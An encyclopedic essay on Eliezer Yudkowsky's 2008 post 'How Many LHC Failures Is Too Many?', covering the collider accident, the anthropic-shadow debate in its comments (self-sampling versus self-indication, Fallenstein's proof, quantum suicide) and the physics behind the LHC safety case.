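# Yudkowsky's "How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?" and the anthropic shadow

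## The collider accident and Yudkowsky's question

*How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* is a short blog post about probability and what people can conclude from the fact that they are still alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published it on 20 September 2008, one day after an accident stopped the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the new particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Some people had feared that collisions in the LHC would destroy the Earth. When the machine broke down, many online commenters cried "Anthropic principle!" They said that if the LHC had worked, it would have made a black hole or something equally fatal, and nobody would be here to discuss it. According to this anthropic explanation, we see the LHC fail because nobody is left in the worlds where it worked.

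Yudkowsky took the remark seriously and asked two questions about it. He first asked how many times the LHC would have to fail, whether 10, 20 or 50, before you started to consider the anthropic explanation. He let readers also count the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger American machine that Congress had cancelled in 1993. He then asked whether, if the LHC had failed 100 times in a row, you would support a standing plan to fire it only when some other disaster struck, such as an act of nuclear terrorism or a worldwide economic collapse. The post is a few paragraphs long and answers neither question. Most of the argument took place in the 140 comments below it.

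### What broke, and when

CERN's operators sent the first beams around the 27-kilometre ring on 10 September. Two faults, which people easily confuse, followed within ten days. Late on 12 September, a short circuit forced the operators to replace a 30-tonne transformer, according to Physics World's *LHC team confronts first major hitch since 'switch on'*. Its failure switched off the main compressors of the cooling system for two sectors of the machine, according to CERN's *LHC progress report, week 1* (2008), and crews replaced the transformer over a weekend.

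The accident behind Yudkowsky's post was far worse. At midday on 19 September, with no beam in the machine, engineers were raising the current in the magnets of the last of the eight sectors. This was the last circuit they had to test, according to CERN Courier's *Incident in sector 3-4 of the LHC* (2008). An electrical connection between two magnets, one of about 65,000 in the ring, gave way. CERN (2008) later determined that within a second an electric arc punctured the vessel that held the liquid helium, helium escaped faster than the relief valves could release it, and the pressure broke some magnets loose from their anchors in the concrete floor. By November, Physics World's *LHC repairs under way* (2008) reported that some 50 magnets would come to the surface and about 20 of them would not go back. Engineers must warm a superconducting machine before they can repair it and then cool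 it down again, so CERN, in *Incident in LHC sector 3-4* (2008), announced a stoppage of at least two months for a kind of fault that would stop an ordinary accelerator for a few days.

The date matters to the anthropic explanation because, two days before the post, CERN still expected the first collisions to be some weeks away. Even if a working LHC would have destroyed the Earth, people in worlds without an accident were still alive on 20 September. Yudkowsky saw this and called the commenters' remark premature. He thought it would begin to make sense, if it could make sense at all, only after an undamaged LHC would have started colliding particles. In a parenthesis, he asked whether someone can foresee a future change in a probability and yet be unable to make the change now. Ordinarily, someone who is sure that next month's evidence will raise an estimate should raise it today. It is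 also hard to say what the new evidence would be, since the collider was already broken and everyone expected to be alive in October.

### Selection effects, branches and quantum suicide

An observation selection effect is a limit on what anyone can observe, set by the conditions observers need to exist. For example, all observers find themselves somewhere that supports life, however rare such places are, so being in one is, by itself, poor evidence of how common they are. The anthropic explanation applies the same reasoning to the LHC. If a working LHC would kill everyone, any surviving observers will see a broken one.

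The phrase "worlds where it worked" suggests that such worlds exist, and many of Yudkowsky's readers took the idea from quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch with its own version of the observer. None of the possible states vanishes "except to our perception", as Quanta Magazine puts it. If quantum chance affects whether a cable joint holds, then the joint held in some branches.

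Quantum suicide means arranging to die in every branch where you don't get the outcome you want, in the hope of experiencing only the branches where you do. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, discusses a lottery version, in which a machine kills the player in every branch where the ticket loses. Only one in a hundred million versions of the player survives, but if there were infinitely many to begin with, infinitely many remain, and all of them are rich. Bruce knew of nobody who had tried it. He found some of the excuses he had heard from believers in many worlds for not trying it disturbingly weak, such as not liking to think of their families left poor and grieving in the losing branches. Yudkowsky's plan to fire the collider when disaster strikes has the same structure, with the whole Earth in place of the player, and several commenters rejected it at once.

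The story of the accelerator that will not start is older than the LHC. Soon after the accident, Anders Sandberg, a researcher on risks to human survival, recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had told it in *Mind Children* (1988). In Sandberg's retelling, a component blows just before a new accelerator's first test. The staff repair it, but a power cut stops the next attempt. More unrelated faults follow, each just before the machine would have run. Eventually some of the scientists realise that collisions at that energy would make the vacuum of space collapse and destroy the universe. People can only observe another breakdown, because no one survives in the branches where the machine runs. Moravec then extended the idea to computers that exploit this effect by destroying every branch in which they have guessed wrongly.

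### How many heads?

Moravec's scientists realize what is happening at some point in the series of failures. Yudkowsky asked how many failures it would take for you to do the same. He based the question on an exercise he first met in the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which is to decide how many times a coin has to come up heads before you believe that somebody has fixed it.

The exercise rests on Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. You start with a prior, the probability you give to a hypothesis before you count the evidence in question. Then you ask how many times more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival, and this number is the likelihood ratio. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

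odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. Ten heads multiply the odds by 1,024, and twenty by 1,048,576, or about a million. If you would consider both possibilities equally likely after the twentieth head, your prior odds against a two-headed coin must have been about a million to one, whether or not you could have named that figure beforehand. Two heads in a row multiply the odds by only four, which is no reason for suspicion unless you were already suspicious. A hundred heads multiply them by more than 10³⁰. Anyone still undecided after that either started with more trust in the coin than anything could have justified or, as Yudkowsky puts it, is taking too long to notice.

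Suppose that a harmless collider has an even chance of failing at each attempt, and that survivors of a deadly one are certain to see it fail. Then Yudkowsky's 10, 20 and 50 failures correspond to prior odds of roughly a thousand, a million and a quadrillion to one against a deadly LHC. These odds change considerably if failures are more common or if one bad design causes many of them. People also dispute whether the survivors' certainty belongs in the calculation, and several commenters argued that with the right probabilities the failures are no evidence of danger.

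Years later a reader asked under the post whether people there had thought the risk worth taking seriously. Yudkowsky replied that the risk was infinitesimal and that the aim was to put a rough number on it by "a method of imaginary updates", which means asking how much imaginary evidence it would take to change your mind. People are bad at telling one in a million from one in a billion by introspection, but they may be better at saying how long a run of breakdowns would have to be before it started to frighten them.

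### Three judgements that do not fit together

Yudkowsky tried the method on himself in a follow-up post, and it went badly. He set out his beliefs about the LHC and found that they implied different numbers.

Yudkowsky would much rather run the collider than press a button with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, which implies that he puts the probability of disaster below one in a million. Yet he did not think he could make a million statements with as much authority as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which implies a probability above one in a million. He then imagined failures that each had a known 50 per cent chance of happening from natural causes, and felt that after 20 in a row he would have a strong urge to bet on a 21st. That urge fits a prior of around one in a million, because 20 such failures in a row have about a one-in-a-million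 chance of happening naturally. With a prior of one in a billion, 20 failures would raise the probability that a working collider would destroy the world to only about one in a thousand, and the chance of a 21st failure would still be about 50 per cent. He had also already allowed for his doubts about whether anthropic reasoning works this way, so the prior behind the urge must have been higher still.

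A commenter using the name Unknown had pointed out that this leads to circular preferences. If Yudkowsky rated each of a million separate risks to the world at less than one in a million, he would prefer any one of them, by name, to the button. But he would prefer the button to a risk drawn at random from the million, since he would expect to have misjudged more than one. A trader could lead him around this circle and charge him for each swap.

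Some readers thought the million statements would be easier to make than they sound. One proposed taking a published file of random bits and stating that the first 20 bits are not a particular string, then doing the same for the next 20, and so on. Each statement would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. That is correct, but those statements are reliable because the odds are known, while the safety of a new accelerator rests on physics arguments that can contain mistakes. Another commenter guessed that perhaps one scientific argument in a thousand is bad, and thought a prior far below that was overconfident without specific evidence, such as the evidence from cosmic rays.

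Yudkowsky did not know which of his judgements to give up. But he was sure that stopping the LHC was not worth anyone's political capital, money or time when these could go to addressing the dangers of superhuman intelligence or nanotechnology.

### Why physicists thought the machine safe

The specific evidence was good. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, examined the feared disasters for CERN's management. Four of the five worked in CERN's own theory division, but anyone can check the calculation at the core of their case. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, strike the Earth constantly, and those above a certain energy collide at least as violently as the LHC's protons. Each second, about 5 such hits land on every 100 trillion square centimetres of the Earth's surface. Over 4.5 billion years that makes more than 3 × 10²² hits, against some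 10¹⁷ collisions planned for each of the LHC's two main detectors. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times, and the Sun about a billion times.

This rules out vacuum bubbles, regions of a lower-energy vacuum that would expand and swallow everything, because if such collisions could set one off, cosmic rays would have done so long ago. For strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of themselves, Ellis and colleagues relied on data from an earlier American collider. The LHC's collisions of heavy nuclei are at least as hot as that collider's, and strangelets need cold, so they likened the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace.

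The simple comparison with cosmic rays was not enough to rule out danger from black holes. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC collides two beams head-on, and some of its products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Physicists expect microscopic black holes, if the LHC can make them at all, to evaporate almost instantly. To address the worst case, Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that the black holes do not evaporate and that they lose their electric charge, which would otherwise stop those made by cosmic rays inside the Earth.

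They then asked how fast such an object would grow. The answer depends on the distance at which gravity changes from the stronger form it would have in extra dimensions to its familiar form. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole in the Earth would need longer than the Sun will last to do any harm. If it is larger, growth could be faster. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes. If the distance is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long before they reached their observed ages of a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case is left. The survival of these stars is also better evidence of safety than the survival of the Earth, because we would be alive to notice if white dwarfs were missing but not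 if the Earth had been destroyed.

### What the collider did next

The restart slipped from the spring of 2009 to the end of the year. On 3 November 2009 a short circuit in an outdoor electrical installation interrupted the cooling of part of the ring. Staff found a piece of baguette at the spot, and CERN blamed a bird. This was the sort of unrelated mishap that Moravec's story requires. Around the same time, two physicists, Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya, were seriously suggesting that influences from the future might cause such machines bad luck. A reader of Yudkowsky's post reported that they proposed that CERN draw a card from a deck of 100 million hearts and one spade, and shut the LHC down or run it only at low energy if the spade came up. In their model, nature itself works against machines that would make large numbers of Higgs particles, so their idea had nothing to do with missing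 observers.

The run of 10, 20 or 50 failures that Yudkowsky asked about never came. The LHC produced its first proton collisions before the end of 2009, and on 4 July 2012 its experimenters announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. CERN ran the machine through three long operating periods, and operators dumped the last beams on 27 June 2026, according to CERN's *Long Shutdown 3*. As of December 2026 the collider is off while crews replace more than a kilometre of it, and an upgraded version should start in 2030. Under the anthropic explanation, nobody could observe a working LHC, but people have observed one for most of the years since Yudkowsky asked his question.

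## Is a failed run evidence that a working one would be fatal?

Many people who commented on Yudkowsky's post assumed that each breakdown would be some evidence of danger, and asked only how much. If a working LHC would destroy the Earth (call this W), everyone still alive will see that it failed (F). If W is false, people survive (S) whether or not the machine works, and only some of them see it fail. By Bayes' rule, a survivor who sees a failure should therefore raise their probability of W.

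Z. M. Davis, a commenter, started with odds of a billion to one against W and guessed that a harmless collider would fail one time in five because the equipment is so delicate. Each failure then multiplies the odds of W by five. Thirteen failures multiply them by about 1.2 billion, which makes them roughly even.

Sandberg posted his own result in the same thread. He thought a harmless collider might fail half the time, so his estimate rises more slowly. With a prior of one in a billion, the first breakdown doubles the probability of W, which reaches 0.001 after 20 breakdowns and 0.52 after 30.

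Another commenter, Brian Jaress, thought the whole exercise was misconceived. He said Yudkowsky's question was more like asking how many heads show that tails would destroy the world than asking how many show that a coin is fixed. This objection is serious because attaching a bomb to tails doesn't make heads more likely, as fixing the coin would.

### What survival does to the prior

A commenter called simon turned this complaint into a proof, and Benja Fallenstein, another commenter, defended it. The proof assumes that the LHC's chance of failing doesn't depend on what would happen if it worked. An electrical joint melts because its resistance is too high, and a collision that never takes place can't affect its resistance. F is therefore as probable under W as under not-W, and Bayes' rule gives

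P(W|F) = P(F|W) × P(W) / P(F) = P(W)

A failed run does not change the probability that a working LHC would be fatal. Adding that we survived doesn't change it either, because a failed LHC cannot kill us, so the failure already implies that we survived.

Davis and Sandberg were right that a survivor is certain to see a failure if W is true. But survival is also evidence against W, because most people who switch on a deadly collider die. To see how the two effects combine, imagine 10,000 equally probable cases. W is true in 100 of them, and the LHC fails in a fifth of those 100 and a fifth of the other 9,900.

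| | LHC fails | LHC works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (a working LHC is deadly) | 20, alive | 80, dead | 100 |
| Not W (it is harmless) | 1,980, alive | 7,920, alive | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

At the start, the odds on W are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Survival removes the 80 cases in which everyone is dead, and the odds fall to 20 to 9,900, or 1 to 495. Seeing a failure then multiplies them by five, as Davis said, and they return to 1 to 99. The first column gives the same answer, since W is true in 20 of its 2,000 cases, or 1 per cent. The argument for the anthropic explanation multiplies the original odds of 1 to 99 by five and arrives at nearly 5 per cent. It includes the fact that survival makes failure more likely under W but leaves out the fact that survival also makes W less likely.

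The cancellation works for any number of failures. Another commenter objected that F does not quite guarantee S, since a comet might kill everyone even if the LHC failed. That is true, but a comet that is equally likely either way drops out of the calculation. A more important exception, which simon acknowledged, is that a new law of physics might both stop the LHC from running and make it deadly if it did. Failures would then be evidence of danger, but for an ordinary causal reason.

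Fallenstein gave an example without any physics. You are one of 10,000 people in a prison. Every morning the guards pick nine-tenths of the remaining prisoners at random and take them away. Some prisoners think the guards set these people free, and others think they shoot them. On the fourth morning the guards take the last nine of your companions, leaving you alone. You have learned nothing about what happened to the others, because the guards would have left you behind with the same probability either way. This is true even though, if they shot the others, every living person from the original group is still in prison and it is no surprise that you are, while if they freed them, only one living person in 10,000 is still there.

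Allan Crossman, who had been arguing the other side, was not sure. He replied that if the guards were shooting people, you could never have seen them choose you, except briefly before you died. That is true, which is why failure is certain for survivors under W. But before the first morning, under either theory, your chance of still being in the cell on the fourth morning was one in 10,000.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

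Yudkowsky at first dismissed the proof with the word "Fail" because he had misread simon's "implies" arrow as a greater-than sign. Once they had cleared this up, he agreed that failures provide no evidence if deadly and harmless universes exist side by side and you don't know which kind you are in. But he said his own question was about an unknown fact of physical law, presuming that we survive. He therefore set P(W|S) equal to P(W). In the table, this means crossing out the 80 fatal cases but leaving the odds at 1 to 99.

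When simon asked where this approach came from, Yudkowsky said it was pretty much that of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on observation selection effects. Yudkowsky described it as self-sampling without self-indication and added, "I know it's wrong but I don't have any better approach to take."

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are two rules for reasoning from the fact that you exist. Under SSA, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers in your reference class who exist in the actual universe. That class might be all humans or all conscious beings. Under SIA, you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. If a deadly LHC would leave fewer observers than a harmless one, SIA counts against the hypothesis that a working LHC would be fatal, a correction that Yudkowsky left out.

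The economist Robin Hanson first wrote in the thread that applying Bayes' rule to the failures was straightforward and that the key question was the prior. After reading the discussion, he changed his mind and sided with simon and Fallenstein. He had already decided to accept SIA, and the LHC case strengthened that view.

A well-known objection to SIA is that it favours theories on which the universe is full of observers, however weak the other evidence for them. Bostrom illustrates this with a "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts such a theory without waiting for an experiment. Fallenstein admitted that this example was worrying, but argued that SSA without SIA leads to a very similar result if the reference class is all conscious observers.

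SSA also requires choosing a reference class. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) note that different choices can lead to substantially different conclusions about life elsewhere in the universe. They argue that their own framework, which combines an SSA-like term with the probability that the reasoner exists at all, avoids this problem as long as the class is large enough for the question.

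An exchange between Crossman and simon shows why the choice matters for the LHC. Crossman imagined that God puts ten people in red rooms, then tosses a coin to decide whether to put nobody or ten million people in blue rooms. You find yourself in a red room. Under SSA this is strong evidence that the blue rooms are empty, since otherwise you would almost certainly have been in one of them. In reply, simon imagined that Zeus has separately put a zillion people in a green room. You were then very unlikely to be in a red room whether or not the blue rooms are occupied, so being in one is only weak evidence that they are empty. Crossman did not see why the green room should change anything unless you could have been one of the people in it. Whether you could have been is the question of who belongs in the reference class. For the LHC, the people in the green room are everyone who lived before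 it was switched on.

### If the danger is the same in every branch

Nick Tarleton pointed out that SSA helps the anthropic explanation when W is true in all branches or in none. If W is true in all of them, no observers anywhere have seen the LHC work, so everyone who observes its fate sees it fail. If the laws of physics instead differ between branches, so that the LHC is deadly in some and harmless in others, Fallenstein's argument holds.

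A calculation that goes beyond the thread shows how much difference this makes. Suppose all branches exist, you weight the people in each by its probability, and your reference class is everyone who ever lives. N people live before the first attempt to run the collider. It is then tried k times in quick succession, and each attempt fails independently with probability z. If nothing destroys the Earth, M people live afterwards.

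If W is false, all M later people exist, and a fraction zᵏ of them are in branches where every attempt failed. If W is true, those zᵏM people are the only later people there are. Under SSA, your chance of being one of them is zᵏM / (N + M) if W is false and zᵏM / (N + zᵏM) if W is true. The likelihood ratio in favour of W is the second divided by the first:

(N + M) / (N + zᵏM)

If you leave out everyone who lived before the first attempt, N is zero and the ratio is 1/zᵏ, the figure Davis and Sandberg used. It grows without limit as failures accumulate. Otherwise, the ratio stays below 1 + M/N. If as many people live before the attempts as after them, for example, it never exceeds 2, however many failures there are. To overcome Davis's prior of a billion to one, the people living after the attempts would have to outnumber those before by about a billion to one.

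Even this limited increase does not come from seeing the failures. Someone who lives before the first attempt and knows that k attempts are coming should make the same update. Under SSA, the chance of being such a person is N / (N + M) if W is false and N / (N + zᵏM) if W is true, which gives the same likelihood ratio. SSA favours W because fewer people ever live if W is true, so everyone should favour it equally, whether they live before or after the breakdowns. The doomsday argument, which infers from our place in history that humanity will probably not last very long, works the same way.

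This also answers Yudkowsky's question about how someone could foresee a change in their probability without being able to make it now. If the reference class includes the earlier people, there is no such change to foresee. The puzzle appears only if N is zero, meaning that people leave the reference class until the attempts are over and then rejoin it if they are still alive. That is hard to justify, since the people who saw the LHC break down in September 2008 were the same people who had been waiting for it to start.

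Adding SIA removes the rest of the effect. SIA weights each hypothesis by its number of observers (N + zᵏM if W is true, N + M if it is false), which makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1. SSA alone also gives 1 if there is only one world and the reference class includes earlier people. The anthropic explanation therefore works only if there are many branches, the danger is the same in all of them, SSA is used without SIA, and the reference class excludes earlier people. Jessica Taylor and Teruji Thomas have since applied related reasoning to past catastrophes.

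### Likelier reasons for a broken collider

Even if someone accepts all of those conditions and keeps the ratio of 1/zᵏ, a long run of failures would have more ordinary explanations. James Miller pointed out that the LHC might have a design flaw that always stops it from working. If such a flaw is much more probable to begin with than a deadly LHC, no number of failures will make the anthropic explanation probable, because both hypotheses predict every failure.

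Multiplying by the same factor at each breakdown treats the breakdowns as independent. But if there is a one in a hundred chance that a single flaw stops the machine every time, a harmless collider has at least that chance of producing any run of failures, however long. The likelihood ratio can therefore never exceed 100, and if W starts at one in a billion, it can't rise above about one in ten million.

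The possibility of sabotage has a similar effect. A commenter called Alejandro thought a secret group of cranks was more likely to sabotage the LHC to save the world than the LHC was to destroy it. When Sandberg included a one-in-a-billion chance of sabotage in his calculation, his estimate for W after 30 failures fell from 0.52 to 0.34. At one in 100 million it is 0.08, and at one in ten million it is 0.01. He doubted that the chance was as high as one in ten million, since the saboteurs would have to stop the machine 30 times without leaving evidence. But because W starts at one in a billion, even a far-fetched alternative can make it much less probable. A reader who found the post years later had a more mundane explanation in mind, and said that if the LHC failed 1,000 times, he would first conclude that he had misunderstood how scientists get their funding.

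The commenter steven objected that if a working LHC were deadly and anthropic selection worked as its supporters supposed, he would expect to find himself in a world whose people were disinclined to build one, rather than one where they built it and a string of coincidences kept it from running. Caledonian replied that people in branches with an LHC will see an LHC, however rare those branches are. That is correct, but under SSA their rarity matters. Suppose that a tenth of all branches never build a collider. If W is true, these branches contain nearly all the survivors, and the likelihood ratio for a long run of failures cannot exceed 10, even with N set to zero. A tenth may be too high or too low, but Congress had already cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which shows that a society can decide against such a machine without any improbable accidents.

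### A theory in which the future breaks colliders

The proof that failures are no evidence assumes that the effects of a working collider cannot influence whether it fails. Nielsen and Ninomiya (2007), in *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider*, dropped that assumption in the theory behind their card draw. Physicists assign every possible history of a system a number called its action, from which they derive the laws of motion. Nielsen and Ninomiya added an imaginary part to the action (a multiple of the square root of minus one). The probability of a history is then proportional to exp(−2S_I), where S_I is the imaginary part and depends on everything that happens in the history, including later events.

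They supposed that making Higgs particles increases S_I, so each particle makes the whole history less probable by a constant factor. A history in which a machine makes huge numbers of them is then far less likely than one in which something, such as a lack of money, stops it first. They found it remarkable that the SSC, which would have been the first machine to make many Higgs particles, had lost its funding with a quarter of the tunnel built. In this theory, unlike in the anthropic explanation, breakdowns would be evidence.

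There was little independent reason to believe Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory. They admitted that an older CERN collider had falsified the simplest version by storing fast particles for long periods without bad luck, and they rescued the theory by assuming that magnetic monopoles exist. In *Spooky Signals from the Future Telling Us to Cancel the LHC!*, Sean Carroll (2009) called the theory crazy but not crackpot, and put its prior probability at less than one in a million.

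Nielsen and Ninomiya's 2007 paper suggested a card draw with about a five-in-a-million chance of closing the LHC, at an expected cost to CERN of about 17,000 Swiss francs. After the 2008 accident, their *Card game restriction in LHC can only be successful!* (2009) explained why they still preferred a card draw to another breakdown. The probability of drawing a particular card is known exactly, whereas nobody knows the probability of an ordinary breakdown, so sceptics can always say that it was more likely than it looked.

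*Is the LHC doomed by signals from the future?*, a blog post from the same month as Carroll's, found a flaw in the design.

 

The post points out that drawing the shutdown card must be more probable than all the ordinary disasters that could stop the LHC combined, or one of those would probably happen instead. But it must also be less probable than the theory itself, or drawing it would not overcome anyone's initial doubts about the theory. Both conditions can hold only for someone who already thinks the theory is more likely than all those disasters combined. Carroll's prior was far too low for that, especially since the machine had just spent a year under repair.

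The LHC later tested the theory without any cards, by making Higgs particles in large numbers. A failure to find the Higgs would have proved little, because many LHC physicists did not expect to find the standard version, according to a 2011 survey that *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) describes.

Nielsen (2015), in *Influence from Future, Arguments*, conceded that the LHC had suffered "too little" bad luck for the theory, but he still counted the accident and the loss of the SSC together as a one-in-five coincidence in its favour. He multiplied this probability by those of several other coincidences and reached odds of about one in 30,000 that they had all arisen by chance, a figure he called optimistic. He had chosen the coincidences after the fact and estimated their probabilities himself, a weakness that he and Ninomiya had designed the card draw to avoid.

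Nielsen ended by imagining that truly bad luck at the LHC, perhaps as soon as the following year, might yet convince humanity. Instead, according to CERN, the collider had delivered 54 million billion proton collisions to each of its two largest experiments by its 2026 shutdown. CERN Courier reported that this total was almost twice the original target.

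## Should a dangerous collider be fired only when disaster strikes?

The last question in Yudkowsky's post is what to do, and people who agree on the physics can still disagree about it. Suppose 100 failures have convinced you that a working LHC would destroy the Earth. You could scrap it, or keep it and fire it only after a disaster such as a terrorist attack. If firing it destroys the Earth in every branch with an attack, the only survivors will be in branches without one, and to them terrorism will seem to have stopped. A later post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, calls this "probability pumping".

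The commenter Nominull mocked the idea by proposing to sort a list very quickly by shuffling it at random, checking whether it is in order, and destroying the world if it isn't. Another commenter replied that this might be stupid and evil, but asked what would stop it from working.

The plan might deter terrorists from attacking, but a threat can do that even if there is only one world. It is harder to say whether there is any reason to carry out the threat after an attack.

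### Nobody moves to a better branch

The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting as Yvain, was going to say yes until he followed the people in ten branches from day to day. In his example, CERN has promised to fire the LHC a week after any major attack, and only the tenth branch will have one, on 1 January 2009. On 31 December everyone is happy. On 2 January the people in the tenth branch have just lived through an attack and know they have a few days left. On 8 January CERN fires the machine and kills them. The people in the other nine branches were never going to have an attack, so the plan has done nothing for them.

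Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, compared this to shooting yourself in the head because someone has stepped on your foot, so that fewer of your surviving selves have sore feet. Hanson said he wouldn't want to kill off most versions of himself even if he were confident that some version would always be alive somewhere.

What, then, would someone have to value for the plan to look good? Suppose a branch without an attack is worth 10, a branch with one is worth 4, and an empty branch is worth nothing. Yvain's ten branches are worth 94 in total if CERN leaves the machine alone and 90 if it fires. But the average over branches that still have people in them rises from 9.4 to 10. The plan appeals only to someone who cares about that average and not about how much survives. (If life after an attack were worse than extinction, firing would raise the total too, but it would then also make sense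 in a single world.)

If the goal is to raise the average across branches, it is hard to justify firing the collider only after terrorist attacks, because any branch slightly worse than the rest also lowers the average. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that anyone who would destroy the world to avert an attack should be willing to use the same method for other goals, and asked whether Yudkowsky would use it to further his own research.

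Fallenstein also found it odd that this preference makes the value of a branch depend on what happens in other branches. If attacks were going to happen in every branch, nearly everyone would rather live through them than have all the branches end, so a branch with an attack must be worth more than an empty one. But if you add up the values of separate branches, destroying only those with an attack is an improvement only if they are worth less than empty ones. A supporter of the plan can accept that the value of a branch depends on the others without contradiction, and some people do. *MWI, copies and probability*, a post that asked readers how they valued copies of themselves, reports that quite a few accepted quantum suicide.

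Sandberg cheerfully argued for the plan in *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth*. He proposed connecting the collider to an internet feed and starting it whenever the stock market fell, terrorists struck or somebody got sick. He answered the worry that this makes the surviving worlds ever more improbable by saying that playing a hand of poker does too, since any particular deal is unlikely. The comparison fails because dealing cards divides the branches without killing everyone in any of them.

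One of his readers objected that killing so many conscious beings to raise the average conflicted sharply with normal values. A reply questioned whether normal values are a good guide here, since we rarely worry about how our actions affect the proportion of happy and unhappy parallel worlds, and the people in the doomed worlds would have built their own machines too. But their consent, if they gave it, would make this a suicide pact without making anyone better off. If Nielsen and Ninomiya were right that the future influences the past, the objection would not apply, because the bad histories would never happen and there would be nobody to kill.

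### A machine that has failed 100 times

Even someone who cares only about the survivors needs a collider that works. After 100 failures in a row, a commenter called prase would expect the next attempt to fail too, which makes the LHC a poor defence against terrorism. Anyone who survives an attack under this plan will see the collider break down when CERN tries to fire it.

Take 1,000 equally probable branches, with an attack in 100 of them and one attempt to fire the LHC after each attack.

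| Chance that the LHC fails when fired | Branches destroyed | Branches left | Branches left that had an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN never fires it | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| 1 in 5 | 80 | 920 | 20 (2.2%) |
| 99 in 100 | 1 | 999 | 99 (9.9%) |

With the delicate but usable machine that Davis imagined, survivors see far fewer attacks, but 80 branches are lost. With a machine that nearly always fails, survivors see almost as many attacks as before. Believers in the anthropic explanation would say that the LHC only looks that unreliable to survivors. Anyone who suspects an ordinary design flaw would expect the result in the last row.

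Sandberg gave the general condition that the chance of a breakdown has to be much smaller than the chance of the outcome you want. This condition can be met for attacks, because most branches don't have one. It is much harder to meet for a lottery. Suppose one ticket in 100 million wins and the collider that kills the losers fails once in a million times. Out of 100 million branches, one contains a winner and about 100 contain a loser whose collider failed, so survivors should expect to have lost. One of Sandberg's readers imagined engineers announcing, after years of improvements, that their collider could now produce lottery wins of £5,000 or less.

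Another reader pointed out that a branch can also survive without a breakdown if its people never learn to build such a machine or lose the ability to, for example because everyone with an IQ above 110 happens to die of a heart attack. If the collider fires at every misfortune, branches like these could make up most of those left, and they would not be paradises.

### Which probability should guide the decision?

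The commenter simon thought that Yudkowsky's way of counting failures as evidence left him with no reason to fear the LHC at all. Yudkowsky had set P(W|S) equal to P(W), so that surviving does not change the probability that a working LHC would be deadly. By Bayes' rule,

P(S|W) = P(W|S) × P(S) / P(W) = P(S)

This means that our chance of surviving is the same if a working LHC is deadly as it is overall. According to simon, someone who believes this shouldn't care whether a working LHC is deadly.

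Yudkowsky replied that anthropic probabilities are not necessarily the ones to use in calculating expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a computer duplicates you if a coin lands tails, and every copy of you gets a cookie. You can be practically certain of getting a cookie however the coin lands, and still value tails twice as much because two people get one. Similarly, he could be certain of finding himself alive and still care how many others were alive.

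This answers simon's charge, but it also means the failures can't support the plan. In the earlier table, the LHC fails in 2,000 cases and is deadly in 20 of them, or 1 per cent, while the anthropic calculation gives nearly 5 per cent. Suppose the next attempt is sure to work, and scrapping the machine would be 3 per cent as bad as losing the Earth. Firing it in all 2,000 cases would lose 20 Earths, while scrapping it in all of them would be as bad as losing 60. Someone who acts on the anthropic figure scraps it, because 5 per cent is more than 3 per cent, and does three times as much damage as someone who uses the ordinary figure.

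Yudkowsky can avoid this by acting on the 1 per cent. But that figure stays the same however many times the LHC fails, so even a hundred failures would give him no more reason to keep it as a doomsday device than he had before the first.

He said he sometimes added up probabilities over observers, but that this led to paradoxes, as did everything else he tried when people were being copied. Stuart Armstrong later proposed an "anthropic decision theory", a way to find the right action in such cases without first settling the anthropic probabilities. He defended it on the practical ground that agents who follow it can make certain gains, and did not claim it was the ideal theory.

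### Nesov's hidden gun

In *No Anthropic Evidence*, Nesov also turned the dispute over evidence into a choice. Someone tosses a coin that you can't see and loads a gun if it lands tails. You then toss your own coin repeatedly until it lands tails or you choose to quit. If it lands tails, the trigger is pulled, and you die if the gun is loaded and go free if it isn't. If you quit, you have a 75 per cent chance of being shot, whatever the hidden coin did. Nesov asks whether you should quit after tossing 1,000 heads in a row.

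If the heads were evidence that the gun is loaded, you should stop tossing, because continuing with a loaded gun means almost certain death. But simon's proof applies here too, because 1,000 heads are equally improbable whether the gun is loaded or empty. The chance that the gun is loaded is still 50 per cent, which is better than 75, so you should keep tossing.

A commenter found an exception that depends on what you value. Suppose the hidden coin stands for a law of physics, so the gun is loaded in all branches or in none, while your own tosses are quantum events that split the branches. If you also think that losing half of your remaining branches is equally bad however few are left, you should quit after the first head.

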